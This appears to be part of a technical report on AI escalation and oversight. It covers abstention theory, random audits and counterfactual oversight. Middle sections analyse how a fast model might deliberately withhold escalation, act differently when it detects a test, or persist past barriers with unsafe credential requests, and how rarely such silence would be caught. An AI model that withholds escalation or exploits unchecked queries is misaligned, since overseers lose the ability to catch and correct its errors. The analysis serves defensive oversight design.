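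Taylor and colleagues wanted guarantees such as no significant mistakes after a certain period, because a single error by a highly capable system could be disastrous. They considered conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible answers that contains the right one about 95% of the time, but rejected this kind of guarantee as too weak. Conformal prediction also assumes that new cases resemble old ones, and that assumption fails if the other side starts disguising its tanks once the classifier is in use.

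KWIK avoids that assumption, but in 2016 Taylor's group knew of efficient KWIK methods only for simple classes, such as short lists of hypotheses or linear functions with few dimensions. They presented the problem as a research direction and had no solution for rich models.

### Checking a whole batch

Later theory makes the problem more manageable by allowing some errors. Goldwasser and colleagues study a classifier that can reject test inputs. It first learns a function *h* from labelled, ordinary examples. An attacker who knows *h*, the true function and the algorithm then replaces any of the test inputs with anything they choose. The classifier sees the whole altered batch, without labels, before deciding which inputs to reject.

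Their algorithm searches for another function in the class that agrees with *h* on every training example but disagrees with it on a large share of the batch. It rejects the inputs where the two differ and repeats the search until no such function remains.

This works because the true function is also in the class and agrees with *h* on the training examples. If *h* were wrong on a large share of the inputs still accepted, the search could find the true function, so the algorithm could not have stopped. Repeating one bad input therefore makes it more likely to be rejected, because the repetition turns a rare disagreement into a frequent one. The algorithm also never rejects training examples, so it seldom rejects ordinary inputs that resemble them.

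The guarantee depends on the class's VC dimension, *d*. This is the largest number of inputs for which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers. With *n* training examples and *n* test inputs, let

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{2d}{n}\log_2 2n} + \frac{1}{n}\log_2\frac{1}{\delta}.$$

With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the algorithm accepts and wrongly answers at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the batch, and rejects at most a share $\varepsilon$ of ordinary inputs. For a VC dimension of 10, 100,000 examples of each kind and $\delta = 0.01$, $\varepsilon$ is about 6%. The formula gives no useful limit for a large neural network, because such a network can fit almost any pattern of answers on an enormous number of inputs.

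The result's three main assumptions are that the true function belongs to the known class, that the right answers do not change between training and use, and that the classifier sees the unlabelled batch before it decides. A follow-up, *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021), describes the unlabelled examples as provably necessary. Goldwasser's group also extend the analysis to a case where no function in the class is perfect, but the guarantee is weaker.

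A chatbot can't wait to collect a day's queries before answering the first. It could instead run the check overnight and flag answers it had already given. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest using the check this way for offensive images. This helps only where someone can still undo the harm.

The guarantee is also still an average, now over the attacker's own batch, so a single disastrous query among 100,000 would hardly affect it. The guarantee does not limit the overseer's workload either. If an attacker replaces half the inputs, the algorithm may reject that entire half, and the overseer could face the kind of backlog that stranded Waymo's cars.

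### Queries that arrive one at a time

Goel and colleagues adapted this idea to a stream of queries. Ordinary queries come at random from a fixed distribution, and an attacker can insert any number of others. The learner doesn't know which are which. Mistakes count against the learner on every query, but abstentions count only on ordinary ones, so a needless escalation here means escalating an ordinary query.

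*Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) gives the sharpest results so far. Its learner tracks every function that fits the answers it has seen. For each new query, it works out how much uncertainty would remain after a "yes" and after a "no". If both would leave a lot, it abstains. Otherwise it predicts the answer that would leave more. Each mistake then removes a fixed fraction of the uncertainty, which limits the number of mistakes.

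If the learner knows the distribution of ordinary queries, then over *T* queries and for any chosen $\beta > 0$,

$$\text{mistakes} \le \frac{d\,\ln(1+\beta)}{\ln(4/3)}, \qquad \text{expected needless escalations} \le \frac{2T}{\beta}.$$

The table applies these formulas to a million queries and a VC dimension of 10.

| β | Mistakes, at most | Expected needless escalations, at most |
|---|---|---|
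| 10 | 83 | 200,000 |
| 1,000 | 240 | 2,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 480 | 2 |

The limit on mistakes holds no matter how many queries the attacker inserts, and even if the attacker adapts to the learner's past decisions. Halving this limit from 480 to 240 raises the limit on needless escalations from 2 to 2,000, which may well be worthwhile if mistakes are serious.

Operators rarely know the exact distribution of ordinary queries. Without it, the best balance keeps mistakes and needless abstentions each on the order of $\sqrt{dT}$, or about 3,000 in this example, and this holds only against an attacker who plans all the insertions in advance. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (2026) proves that a combined total on the order of $\sqrt{T}$ can be unavoidable, and Blanchard's group extend this lower bound to classes of any VC dimension.

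Their guarantee requires more structure in the class when the attacker adapts. For linear classifiers with *p* features and *T* queries, it includes a term of order $p^5 (\ln T)^5$. With ten features and a million queries, that term is far larger than *T*, so the guarantee is informative only over much longer runs.

These results fit escalation poorly because they assume different feedback. In the main version, the learner finds out the right answer after every query, and in a harder version it finds out only when it doesn't abstain. An escalation scheme reveals the answer only when the learner does abstain, so a learner that improves by discovering its mistakes can't learn from the ones it makes without escalating. The results also assume that abstaining on an attacker's query carries no penalty, which is doubtful when a person has to read the query.

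### Asking for help to avoid catastrophe

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that gets feedback only when it asks a mentor, as in an escalation scheme. They care about the chance of getting through the whole run without a catastrophe, meaning any harm that nobody can repair. If $\mu_t$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at step *t*, given that none has happened yet, the chance of avoiding it throughout is

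$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t.$$

A small average risk per step is not enough. If an agent has a 0.1% risk at each of 1,000 steps, its chance of getting through safely is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. The agent's total risk therefore has to approach the mentor's.

Their first result is negative. If the agent asks for help on a share of steps that shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer, then in the worst case it is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible inputs into many small sections, each with its own safe action. The agent never asks about most sections, so it has to guess in them. The result holds even when inputs arrive at random and the agent knows them all in advance, because it still doesn't know which actions are safe.

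Success becomes possible under two further conditions. One is local generalisation, which means that an action the mentor considers right in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. If $\pi(x)$ is the mentor's action for input $x$, then for some constant $L$,

$$\left|\mu_t(x, \pi(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi(x'))\right| \le L\,\lVert x - x' \rVert.$$

The other is that the mentor's behaviour belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. The class may have a finite Littlestone dimension, which is roughly the number of mistakes an opponent can force on even the best learner. A finite VC dimension is also enough if the inputs are "smooth", meaning that the opponent chooses a spread-out distribution and each input is drawn from it at random.

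The smoothness assumption rules out an attacker who keeps sending one bad input. Assuming a finite Littlestone dimension instead allows for that attacker but excludes many simple classes, including the tax rule with an unknown cutoff. Plaut and colleagues left open whether a finite VC dimension is enough when an opponent can choose every input exactly.

Their algorithm mostly follows a standard learning method, which it updates by asking the mentor at random steps. It also asks whenever the current input is too far from every earlier input where the mentor took the action the algorithm is about to take. The learning method keeps mistakes rare, and the distance check limits the harm from each one. This goal is weaker than KWIK's, which allows no mistakes. The researchers prove that avoiding all mistakes is impossible in general, even with smooth inputs and a finite VC dimension.

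As the run gets longer, the agent's extra risk and its rate of asking both go to zero, but very slowly when inputs have many dimensions. With *n* dimensions, the number of questions in $T$ steps grows as $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a million steps would require 100,000 questions with one dimension and about 720,000 with ten. Language models usually represent text with hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

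Local generalisation is plausible for a robot that moves a few centimetres, but less so for text, where adding "not" or shifting a decimal point in a drug dose can reverse the right action. The theory requires only that some representation of the inputs places such similar-looking texts far apart, but a working gate would have to measure distance in such a representation. Detectors of unfamiliar inputs often fail because their features don't capture the difference that matters.

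*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions change the situations they face later. The agent never gets to start again, and there may be infinitely many situations. Its average reward per step approaches the mentor's while its rate of asking falls to zero. The proof still needs local generalisation and a learnable class, and the guarantees again weaken steeply as the number of dimensions grows.

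### Making deferral robust to small changes

Researchers have shown that the routers in these systems are open to manipulation. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, propose a defence for systems that assign each query to one of several models or experts. They train the gate on the worst version of each training example within a small distance $\gamma$. If $\ell(x')$ is the loss from the gate's decision on input $x'$, the aim is to minimise

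$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\max_{\lVert x' - x \rVert \le \gamma} \ell(x')\right].$$

This quantity takes the maximum around each ordinary query and then averages over those queries, so it lies between an average and a worst case. A rare query with a very bad worst case still adds little to the average.

The paper proves that minimising its training loss leads towards the best value of this quantity that a gate can achieve, but not that this value is low. The proof assumes that ordinary examples come independently from one fixed distribution and that an attacker can change each of them only slightly. It covers the gate alone and treats the models and experts as fixed, so protecting the fast model's answers is a separate task.

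A limit on distance makes sense for images, where an attacker can adjust every pixel by a small amount. It fits chatbots less well, because users can write new queries that are far from any training example.

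## When the fast model withholds escalation on purpose

Suppose an operator finds a query that the fast model answered itself but clearly should have escalated. The log contains the query and the wrong answer, but not the reason the model didn't escalate. There are three possible reasons.

- Misjudgement: the model does not know that the query is hard.
- Trained reluctance: the model has information that the query is hard, but training has penalised escalation, so it escalates too little.
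- Withholding: the model recognises that it should escalate, but keeps the query because a review would get in the way of an aim of its own.

Trained reluctance and withholding both count as deliberate under-escalation, because in each case the model has the information it needs to escalate. Improving the rewards corrects trained reluctance, but a model that withholds may respond to the new rewards only where it expects them to apply.

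### How rewards alone can produce silence

Suppose training gives a model one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an escalation. Let $f$ be the model's chance of answering a certain kind of query correctly, and $q$ the chance that it escalates. Its average reward is

$$(1 - q)\,f.$$

Raising $q$ lowers this reward unless $f$ is zero, so training pushes the model to stop escalating any kind of query that it sometimes gets right. If it has a 10% chance of being right, answering earns 0.1 points on average and escalating earns none. The model may represent that 10% accurately and still learn to answer, without any aim of hiding something from the overseer.

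*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proves that when a grader gives one point for a right answer and zero for everything else, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model believes about the answer. The paper also finds that the vast majority of popular evaluations grade this way.

Partial credit for escalating helps only if it is large enough. If escalating earns 0.3 points, the model does best by answering whenever its chance of being right is above 30%. Developers can instead give nothing for escalating and subtract $k$ points for a wrong answer. Answering then earns $f - k(1 - f)$ on average, which is positive when

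$$f > \frac{k}{1 + k}.$$

If a correct answer earns one point and escalating earns zero, a one-point penalty for wrong answers makes answering worthwhile whenever the model is more than 50% likely to be right. For the model to answer only when it is at least 96% likely to be right, the penalty has to be 24 points.

Experiments broadly agree with this calculation. In *KARL* (2026), rewarding only right answers improved accuracy but eliminated abstention. A fixed scheme of +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer could instead make the model abstain so much early in training that it did not recover. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gave a full point for either a right answer or an expression of uncertainty. Qwen3-8B had rarely abstained before, but after this training it abstained on 55.2% of one set of questions and 27.5% of another. The simple calculation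 predicts that it would abstain on everything. According to the paper, the model could earn the same reward with less change to its behaviour by keeping the answers it was confident about.

A model's willingness to escalate is also largely separate from its confidence. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) had eight models predict human decisions and other outcomes, such as loan approvals and hotel cancellations. They told each model how accurate a simple rule was on similar cases, then asked it to either act on its prediction or escalate. GPT-5-mini escalated half the time when the stated accuracy was about 53%, while the smaller GPT-5-nano did so at about 91%. These thresholds were largely independent of the models' apparent estimates of their own accuracy. Two models with the same estimate can therefore make opposite decisions even if neither is withholding escalation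 on purpose.

The thresholds were also easy to move. When the penalty for a wrong decision is four times the penalty for an escalation, the best threshold is 75%. GPT-5-mini made the right choice 64.7% of the time by default and 87.1% of the time when the prompt stated the penalties and the model reasoned for longer. An operator who sees too few escalations should try changes like these before suspecting a hidden aim.

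In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for the same gap inside ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They compared each model's strongest tendency to answer with its strongest tendency to abstain, just before it began its reply. The difference separated answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well, with an average AUROC of 0.811. But on 27% of the unanswerable questions, the models leaned towards answering. Some parts of each network pushed towards an answer in early layers, and others pushed towards abstention in later layers, often too weakly to reverse the decision.

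The researchers call this a failure of control rather than knowledge. That probably isn't true of all of the 27%, since an AUROC of 0.811 means the models may have misjudged some questions. But a small predictor trained on the activity of those parts made the right choice 12.2 percentage points more often than the models' own leaning did, so the models contained useful information that their decisions did not reflect.

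### The argument from tests to unchecked use

Withholding creates a problem that better calibration cannot solve. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A calibration test measures behaviour on queries where someone checks the answers.
2. A model that can tell checked queries from unchecked ones can behave differently on each.
3. Good calibration in tests therefore does not establish that the model will escalate when nobody checks.

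Let $z = 1$ when someone will check the answer even if the model keeps the query, and $z = 0$ when nobody will. A test estimates the first of these probabilities, but the operator needs the second:

$$\Pr[\text{escalate} \mid \text{hard}, z = 1] \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Pr[\text{escalate} \mid \text{hard}, z = 0].$$

If the model's decision depends only on the query, and the test queries are typical, the two probabilities are equal. If the decision can also depend on $z$, a perfect test result is compatible with any value of the second probability from 0 to 1. A larger test gives a more precise estimate of the first probability but no information about the second. This differs from distribution shift because the queries themselves may be the same.

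### Objections and replies

One objection to the first premise is that operators can test models on realistic queries, or on real ones. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the model mentioned being in a test during safety evaluations and during ordinary use. The rates were similar, except in a jailbreak evaluation. This is mildly reassuring, but the report notes that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. A better answer to the premise is to check a random sample of the queries the fast model kept in ordinary use, drawn after it has answered them. The argument loses force as tests become less separate from use.

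The second premise matters only if the model can tell the cases apart. In a pure escalation scheme, nobody checks the queries the model doesn't escalate in ordinary use, so the model only has to recognise whether it is being tested.

Current models are moderately good at telling tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of three large developers did better than its predecessors. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a probe could separate test prompts from deployment prompts in all six models tested, with an AUROC above 0.7.

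These figures may overstate what a model does unprompted. Li and colleagues treat theirs as an upper bound, because a model that can't recognise a test when asked directly is unlikely to do so unasked. That assumes the models answered honestly, which nobody has tested. The choice of transcripts also affected the scores, since the models judged text written by Claude to be more like real use than text written by other models. But even an AUROC of 0.76 is too high for an operator to assume that a model can't tell a test from real use.

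The most serious objection is that no such aim may exist. A small model trained to answer customer questions may have no goal that an overseer's review would threaten. Recognising a test is also different from acting on it, and the evidence that models do act on it is mixed:

- *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models that measured how much their compliance with requests depended on whether they thought anyone was observing. The difference was above 1% in only five.
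- *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment that added or removed statements about being tested in models' reasoning. This had at most small effects on their answers.
- *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a test by Anthropic with the opposite result. When researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's tendency to say it was in a test, it became more likely in some cases to take harmful actions.

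The conclusion is only about what a test can establish, not whether any particular model withholds escalation. A model can also behave differently in tests without having an aim, because training can tie a habit to the look of a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes a harmless example in which researchers trained a model to add optional type hints to its Python code in tests but not in deployment. This shows that a model can learn to behave differently in the two settings, but not that ordinary training produces such a difference. How much an operator should spend on guarding against deliberate withholding depends on how likely a model is to have that aim, which the argument leaves open.

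Another objection, that a few failures would expose the model, is persuasive if the model withholds often or the errors do visible damage, but weaker if its aim involves only a few queries. The hypothetical service with 100,000 queries a day has 800 silent errors without any withholding. If the fast model also kept 20 queries that it would otherwise have escalated, and got them all wrong, the error rate on kept queries would rise from 0.89% to 0.91%. In a sample of 1,000 kept queries, the operator would expect about nine errors either way. Even if one of the 20 were discovered, it would look like the misjudgements that happen every day.

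### When an agent's own report triggers the audit

Townsend (1979) studies a similar problem in economics in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*. Two parties, such as an investor and a firm, share a risk, but only the firm knows its profit. An audit would reveal the profit but costs money, and the firm itself announces whether one will take place. Similarly, a fast model that acts as the gate decides whether a case is escalated.

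Townsend proves that the firm will follow the contract only under two conditions. Without an audit, it must pay a fixed amount, because the payment can't depend on something only the firm knows. With an audit, its payment plus the cost of the audit must be less than that fixed amount. Suppose the fixed payment is 100 and an audit costs 5. A firm with a profit of 60 might owe only 50 after an audit, for a total of 55. It has a reason to ask for the audit, since it would owe 100 without one. Under Townsend's assumptions, the best contract requires an audit only when profits are low, which makes it resemble ordinary debt with bankruptcy.

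This contract works because the agent loses a lot by staying silent. In a pure escalation scheme the fast model faces no such loss, so letting it trigger its own audit becomes a weakness.

Townsend also shows that random audits can do better than a fixed rule of auditing every firm that reports a low profit. A somewhat lower chance of an audit still deters false reports and saves money. Mookherjee and Png (1989), in *Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution*, extend this to taxes and insurance, showing that in very general circumstances it is best to audit some reports at random and to reward taxpayers whom an audit finds to be truthful.

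### How large the penalty must be

For an agent that weighs costs and benefits, the condition for deterrence is simple. Let $g$ be what the agent gains by staying silent about a query it should escalate, $p$ the chance that someone checks the query anyway, and $L$ the penalty if the check exposes it. Compared with escalating, silence is worth $g - pL$ on average. Escalating is the better choice when

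$$pL > g.$$

The table below shows how the required rate of checks depends on the penalty if the gain is one unit. The last column applies each rate to the 90,000 queries that the hypothetical service keeps each day.

| Penalty | Chance of a check must exceed | Checks per day |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 9,000 |
| 50 | 2% | 1,800 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 90 |

These figures assume that a check always exposes the problem. If the overseer notices it only 80% of the time, a penalty of 50 requires checks on 2.5% of kept queries. In *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026), the agent also loses its gain when caught, so the condition becomes $p(g + L) > g$ if an honest report and a misleading one take equal effort to write. With a penalty of 50, this lowers the required rate from 2% to 1.96%.

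As the chance of a check falls towards zero, the required penalty grows without limit. *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proves this for its own contracts and concludes that any fixed penalty fails once checks are rare enough. In a pure escalation scheme, queries that the fast model keeps are never checked, so no penalty is enough.

Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, study a welfare agency that can audit only some applicants. A false claim is worth its payment minus the penalty times the chance of an audit. If two claims carry the same penalty, the one with the larger payment therefore needs more frequent audits to be equally unattractive. With a penalty of 50 units, raising the payment from one unit to five raises the required audit rate from 2% to 10%. On subjects where a bad answer could do serious harm, an operator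 could likewise check a larger share of the queries the fast model keeps, provided that the fast model does not decide which subjects those are.

### Audits that punish honest reports

An audit that depends on an agent's report can give the agent a reason to stay silent even when it gains nothing from a wrong answer. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ask a model to rate, from 0 to 1, how much each part of a question influenced its answer. An auditor then replaces a part a few times and records the fraction of replacements that change the answer. The model's penalty is the squared difference between its rating and that fraction.

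Suppose replacing one part changes the answer half the time, and the auditor makes three replacements. If the auditor checks the part, an honest rating of 0.5 has an expected penalty of 0.083, because three trials give only a rough result, and a rating of 0 has an expected penalty of 0.333. But if the auditor checks only parts that the model rates as important, a rating of 0 receives no penalty, so the model does better by staying silent about the part than by rating it honestly. If the auditor instead checks every part with a 20% chance, the expected penalties are 0.017 for honesty and 0.067 for silence. Zhang's group prove that a small chance of a check is enough to make honesty better than complete silence, as long as that chance does not depend on the report.

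They also gave five commercial language models a choice between honest reporting and silence, and spelled out the payoffs. The models switched almost completely from one to the other when the audit rule changed. Language models can therefore follow audit incentives when a prompt explains them, but the result is weak evidence about how they respond to unstated incentives.

Escalation logs can create the same incentive by accident. Suppose a log records errors only on escalated queries, and developers subtract a point for each recorded error. If the model has a 60% chance of getting a tax calculation wrong, escalating it carries an expected penalty of 0.6 points, while keeping it carries none. Training on this score would make the model reluctant to escalate.

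### Does deterrence work on a trained model?

The condition $pL > g$ applies to someone who knows about the penalty, expects to bear it and cares about it. A taxpayer usually does, but a fast model may not. Its weights normally stay fixed during use, so a check after it has answered does not affect it at that moment. The operator can retrain or replace it later, but whether that counts as a loss for the model depends on its aims, if it has any. The model would also have to believe that the checks happen.

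Nobody can estimate how much a model would gain from one unreviewed answer, whereas a tax authority can estimate how much someone saves by hiding income. If the model's gain were very large, no practical penalty would outweigh it. Townsend's result that audits can become extremely rare requires an agent whose possible loss has no limit. It also assumes that audits are always accurate, but an overseer sometimes misses a bad answer.

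The same arithmetic is more useful for designing training rewards. Suppose developers stop penalising errors on escalated queries and instead subtract 0.04 points for each escalation. They check a random 2% of kept queries and subtract 50 points for each error they find. The average penalty for keeping a wrong answer is then 0.02 × 50, or one point, the same as checking every kept query and subtracting one point per error. On the tax calculation, the model loses 0.6 points on average if it keeps the query and 0.04 if it escalates. Training can act on that difference even if the model does not predict the penalties.

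Penalising missed escalations during training corrects a trained reluctance to escalate, but it is less certain to remove deliberate withholding. Training makes a behaviour rarer in the situations where it is penalised. A model could learn to escalate hard queries in general, or only in situations that resemble the ones where checks happened, and both would earn the same reward during training.

### How much direct evidence there is

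There is almost no direct evidence of deliberate withholding. No published experiment appears to have shown a fast model serving an aim of its own by keeping a query that it recognised it should escalate. There is much better evidence that training can make a model reluctant to escalate.

The closest evidence comes from Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*. They gave eight models 102 software repair tasks and introduced faults, such as making the files read-only. Six of the twelve kinds of fault were barriers that only outside help could remove. In 98.6% of the runs with these barriers, the agent's own commands produced enough evidence to show that it needed help, on average after about eight steps. The agents then made 39 more tool calls on average, and about a third continued to the 80-step limit. Some also made unsafe requests, such as trying to read protected credentials.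 Every unsafe request the researchers detected came after the evidence had appeared.

The agents could already end a run honestly by reporting that they had not verified their work. When the researchers added a tool for escalating to a human, with instructions for using it, the share of runs that reached the limit fell from 34.0% to 6.7%, and the share with unsafe requests fell from 3.89% to 0.68%. A model that wanted to avoid human attention would have had little reason to use the new tool. The result fits the researchers' explanation that training to complete tasks makes agents persist for too long.

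Some of the failures may also have been misjudgement. The researchers used fixed rules to decide when a run contained enough evidence, and a run could meet those rules without the model having drawn the conclusion. Qwen3-Coder-30B used the escalation tool in only 19.7% of the runs with barriers. On a separate set of tasks, automatic reminders that listed the evidence raised its escalation rate from 16.3% to 42.5%, which suggests that it had often failed to connect the evidence on its own.

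The lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring, because an ordinary escalation log would not reveal them. AI control, a branch of AI safety research, does not assume that the model is honest and has a trusted component decide whether to escalate.

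## Safeguards that do not rely on the fast model's judgement

A random draw is the simplest trusted component for choosing which queries the overseer sees. Other components select queries by how much several predictors disagree, how much harm a mistake could do, or a score from a separate gate.

### Counterfactual oversight

In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano notes that training data goes out of date and contains coincidental patterns that do not hold in use. Counterfactual oversight addresses both of these familiar problems by taking the training data from the system's current work. People label a small random subset of the cases the system handles, and the system keeps learning from those labels. The random selection happens only after the system has made its decision, so a person might review any case.

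In an escalation scheme, this means random checks of kept queries. Let $z = 1$ if the draw selects a kept query and $z = 0$ if it does not. If the draw ignores the query's content and the model cannot predict it, then

$$\Pr[\text{wrong} \mid \text{kept}, z = 1] = \Pr[\text{wrong} \mid \text{kept}, z = 0].$$

A model may recognise a calibration test and behave better in it. It cannot recognise a random check in this way, because the checked queries are ordinary queries that it has already answered. The checked queries stop being representative of the rest if the draw follows a pattern, for example if reviewers only look at queries from Monday mornings. Christiano would be surprised if researchers ever needed a cryptographic random number generator for this, but an operator worried that the model may deliberately fail to escalate might as well use one, because it takes almost no effort.

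The rate of checks can be very low. *human in the counterfactual loop* gives the example of a coin that lands heads 0.001% of the time, which for 90,000 kept queries means about one review a day. Whether or not the coin lands heads, the system predicts what the reviewer would say and uses that prediction in its decision. The review can come long afterwards, so a person or even a large group can spend days on one case. The essay gives two reasons not to reduce the rate to zero: reviewers need practice, and the system needs examples of their judgement.

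When the system mispredicts what the reviewer would say about a query, the mistake still goes through unless the random draw selects that query for checking. But the checks also measure how often the system makes these mistakes, and an operator can use that measurement even if the model never learns from it.

### What 1,000 checks a day can find

The hypothetical service keeps 90,000 queries a day. If the overseer checks 1,000 of them at random, each silent error has a one in 90 chance of being selected. The table assumes that the overseer recognises every error it sees.

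| Silent errors a day | Expected finds a day | Days of checks for a 95% chance of at least one find |
|---|---|---|
| 6,800 | 76 | 1 |
| 5,000 | 56 | 1 |
| 800 | 9 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 27 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 268 |

With 800 silent errors, the overseer finds about nine a day. With 10, it takes about nine days on average to find one.

The two largest figures come from the earlier examples in which the queries changed but the escalation rate did not show it. Random checks would reveal either change within a day.

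A single day's checks give only a rough estimate of the total. Nine errors in 1,000 checks give a 95% confidence interval of about 370 to 1,530 silent errors a day. Ten days of similar results narrow the interval to about 640 to 990.

Finding no errors at all is weaker evidence than it sounds. If the true error rate is $p$, the chance of *n* clean checks in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible:

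$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 3,000 clean checks, the limit is 0.1%, which still allows 90 silent errors a day. To lower the limit to one error a day, the overseer would need about 270,000 clean checks, or nine months' work.

The overseer's mistakes also matter more as silent errors become rare. If it wrongly objects to 1% of right answers, it raises about ten false alarms a day, roughly as many as the nine real errors it finds when there are 800 silent errors a day. With only 10 silent errors a day, it would raise about 90 false alarms for each real error it found. A second reviewer for the flagged answers would remove most of the false alarms with little extra work, provided the two reviewers do not share misconceptions.

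Random checks also provide evidence about the benefit of a stricter gate, which an escalation log lacks. In ten days, the overseer finds about 89 errors, and each one represents about nine silent errors a day. Suppose 40 of the 89 had scores just above the threshold, in a band that contains 5,000 kept queries a day. Escalating that band would send the overseer about 360 more errors a day, or one for every 14 extra escalations.

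### Mistakes nobody can undo

If the overseer checks one kept query in 90 at random, a query that leads to an irreversible disaster has about a 1.1% chance of being checked. Even then, the check can't prevent the harm if someone has already acted on the answer. To have a 95% chance of stopping one disastrous answer, the operator would have to hold back 95% of kept queries until the overseer had read them, which would remove nearly all of the savings.

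Christiano makes the condition explicit in *low stakes alignment*. He calls a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so that people care only about average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. The system may do badly for a while after the queries change, but retraining corrects it before the losses add up. Let $\rho$ be the most that one decision can cost, and let *k* be the number of decisions the system makes before it can learn from any given one. The aim is for the total shortfall over *T* decisions, compared with a well-behaved model, to stay on the order of

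$$\rho k \sqrt{T}.$$

The average shortfall per decision then shrinks as *T* grows. But the limit is proportional to $\rho$, so it is worthless if one decision can destroy everything. Proofs of this kind require simple, convex learning problems. Christiano expects a similar result for neural networks but offers only an informal argument.

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) proposes searching for examples that make the model fail, and training on them, when catastrophic outcomes are possible. An operator can search for such examples before deployment, whereas random checks find them only when they happen to turn up.

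### Asking the most useful question

A random check usually lands on a good answer, so the overseer spends most of their effort confirming that nothing is wrong. Christiano posed an open problem about how to do better. A system answers 100,000 questions a day by predicting what a person would say, and the person has time to answer only one. The day goes well only if every prediction is acceptable. Christiano asks whether the predictor can help choose which question the person answers, so that there are as few bad days as possible.

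He measures prediction error in bits, which are higher when the predictor gave less probability to the person's actual answers. He assumes that a good enough predictor exists and that the actual one does at most 10 bits worse than it over any sequence of questions. A day can go badly only if the expected excess error across all its questions is at least one bit. A question picked at random reveals on average only a hundred-thousandth of that, so it could take a million bad days, or about 2,700 years, to use up the 10 bits.

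The problem is much easier if the operator can look inside the predictor and finds, say, 1,000 separate candidates, at least one of them good. Each day the person answers a question on which the candidates disagree. If answers are clear-cut, each one eliminates at least one candidate, as in KWIK learning, so there are at most 999 bad days. Christiano doubts that any method can guarantee far fewer, because each candidate might be wrong about a different question, in which case each answer would test only one candidate.

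An operator cannot compare candidate predictors inside a neural network, but could ask the network which questions it expects to get wrong. However, some answers are unpredictable for everyone, such as which of two similar pictures a person will prefer, and asking about those teaches the predictor little. The useful questions are those where a good predictor would do much better than the current one, and Christiano knew of no clear way to find them from the predictor alone. Another problem for oversight is that this method again relies on a model's judgement of its own weaknesses.

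Christiano also describes a harder version that resembles iterated amplification. To estimate how many 100-bit prime numbers there are, a person might ask how many begin with 0 and how many begin with 1, then split each question again. This produces a tree with far more questions than anyone could check, and a bad answer deep in the tree can make the answer at the top wrong. He thought that if this version proved impossible to solve, it would be a real challenge to building systems this way.

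Asking the person about questions on which candidates disagree can also give a malicious candidate too much influence. *A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors* warns that such a candidate could deliberately disagree about a strange question that does harm when a person reads it. The paper's refined scheme uses only questions that arise in ordinary use, one at a time. If candidates with good records disagree significantly, the system asks the person, gives their answer to the user and scores each candidate against it. Otherwise, it gives the user the candidates' shared answer. This prevents a malicious candidate from making up a question, though it can still wait for a particular one to arrive.

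Both versions assume that at least one candidate is good and that the operator can see each candidate's predictions. The refinement also assumes that it is safe to ask a person ordinary questions, and that the person can answer while the system waits. Because candidates may disagree at a bad moment, the essay suggests looking ahead for disputed questions, but with a deliberately weak search so that no candidate can plant one.

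The assumption that one candidate is good is probably the hardest to satisfy. Models can make the same mistakes, as they did in the coding test by Kaddour and colleagues, so an operator who asks only about cases where the models disagree would still need to check other cases at random.

### Escalation by stakes

If one wrong answer to a type of query could do irreparable damage, the operator can send every query of that type to the overseer, however confident the fast model is. The optimal rule can still keep a dangerous query from the overseer if the estimated gain from escalation is far too low, but a mandatory rule does not use that estimate.

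Suppose 2,000 of the service's kept queries each day concern drug doses, and the fast model gets 10 of them wrong. Sending them all to an overseer who corrects 95% of errors takes about 210 escalations for each error removed. This would not be worth doing for film trivia, but it is probably well worth doing for doses. The extra escalations also raise the overseer's workload by a fifth, from 10,000 queries a day to 12,000, so the operator must plan for them to avoid a backlog like the one Waymo's remote staff faced.

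Applying the rule requires a reliable way to recognise high-stakes queries without depending on the fast model. A topic classifier is one option, but OpenAI's biology classifier missed 4% of the biology in its test, and a user can disguise a topic. It is safer to apply the rule to actions where possible. For example, the software that carries out a bank transfer receives the amount regardless of the conversation, and can block transfers over £10,000 that lack approval. The limit should also apply to the daily total, because an attacker could split a payment into smaller ones.

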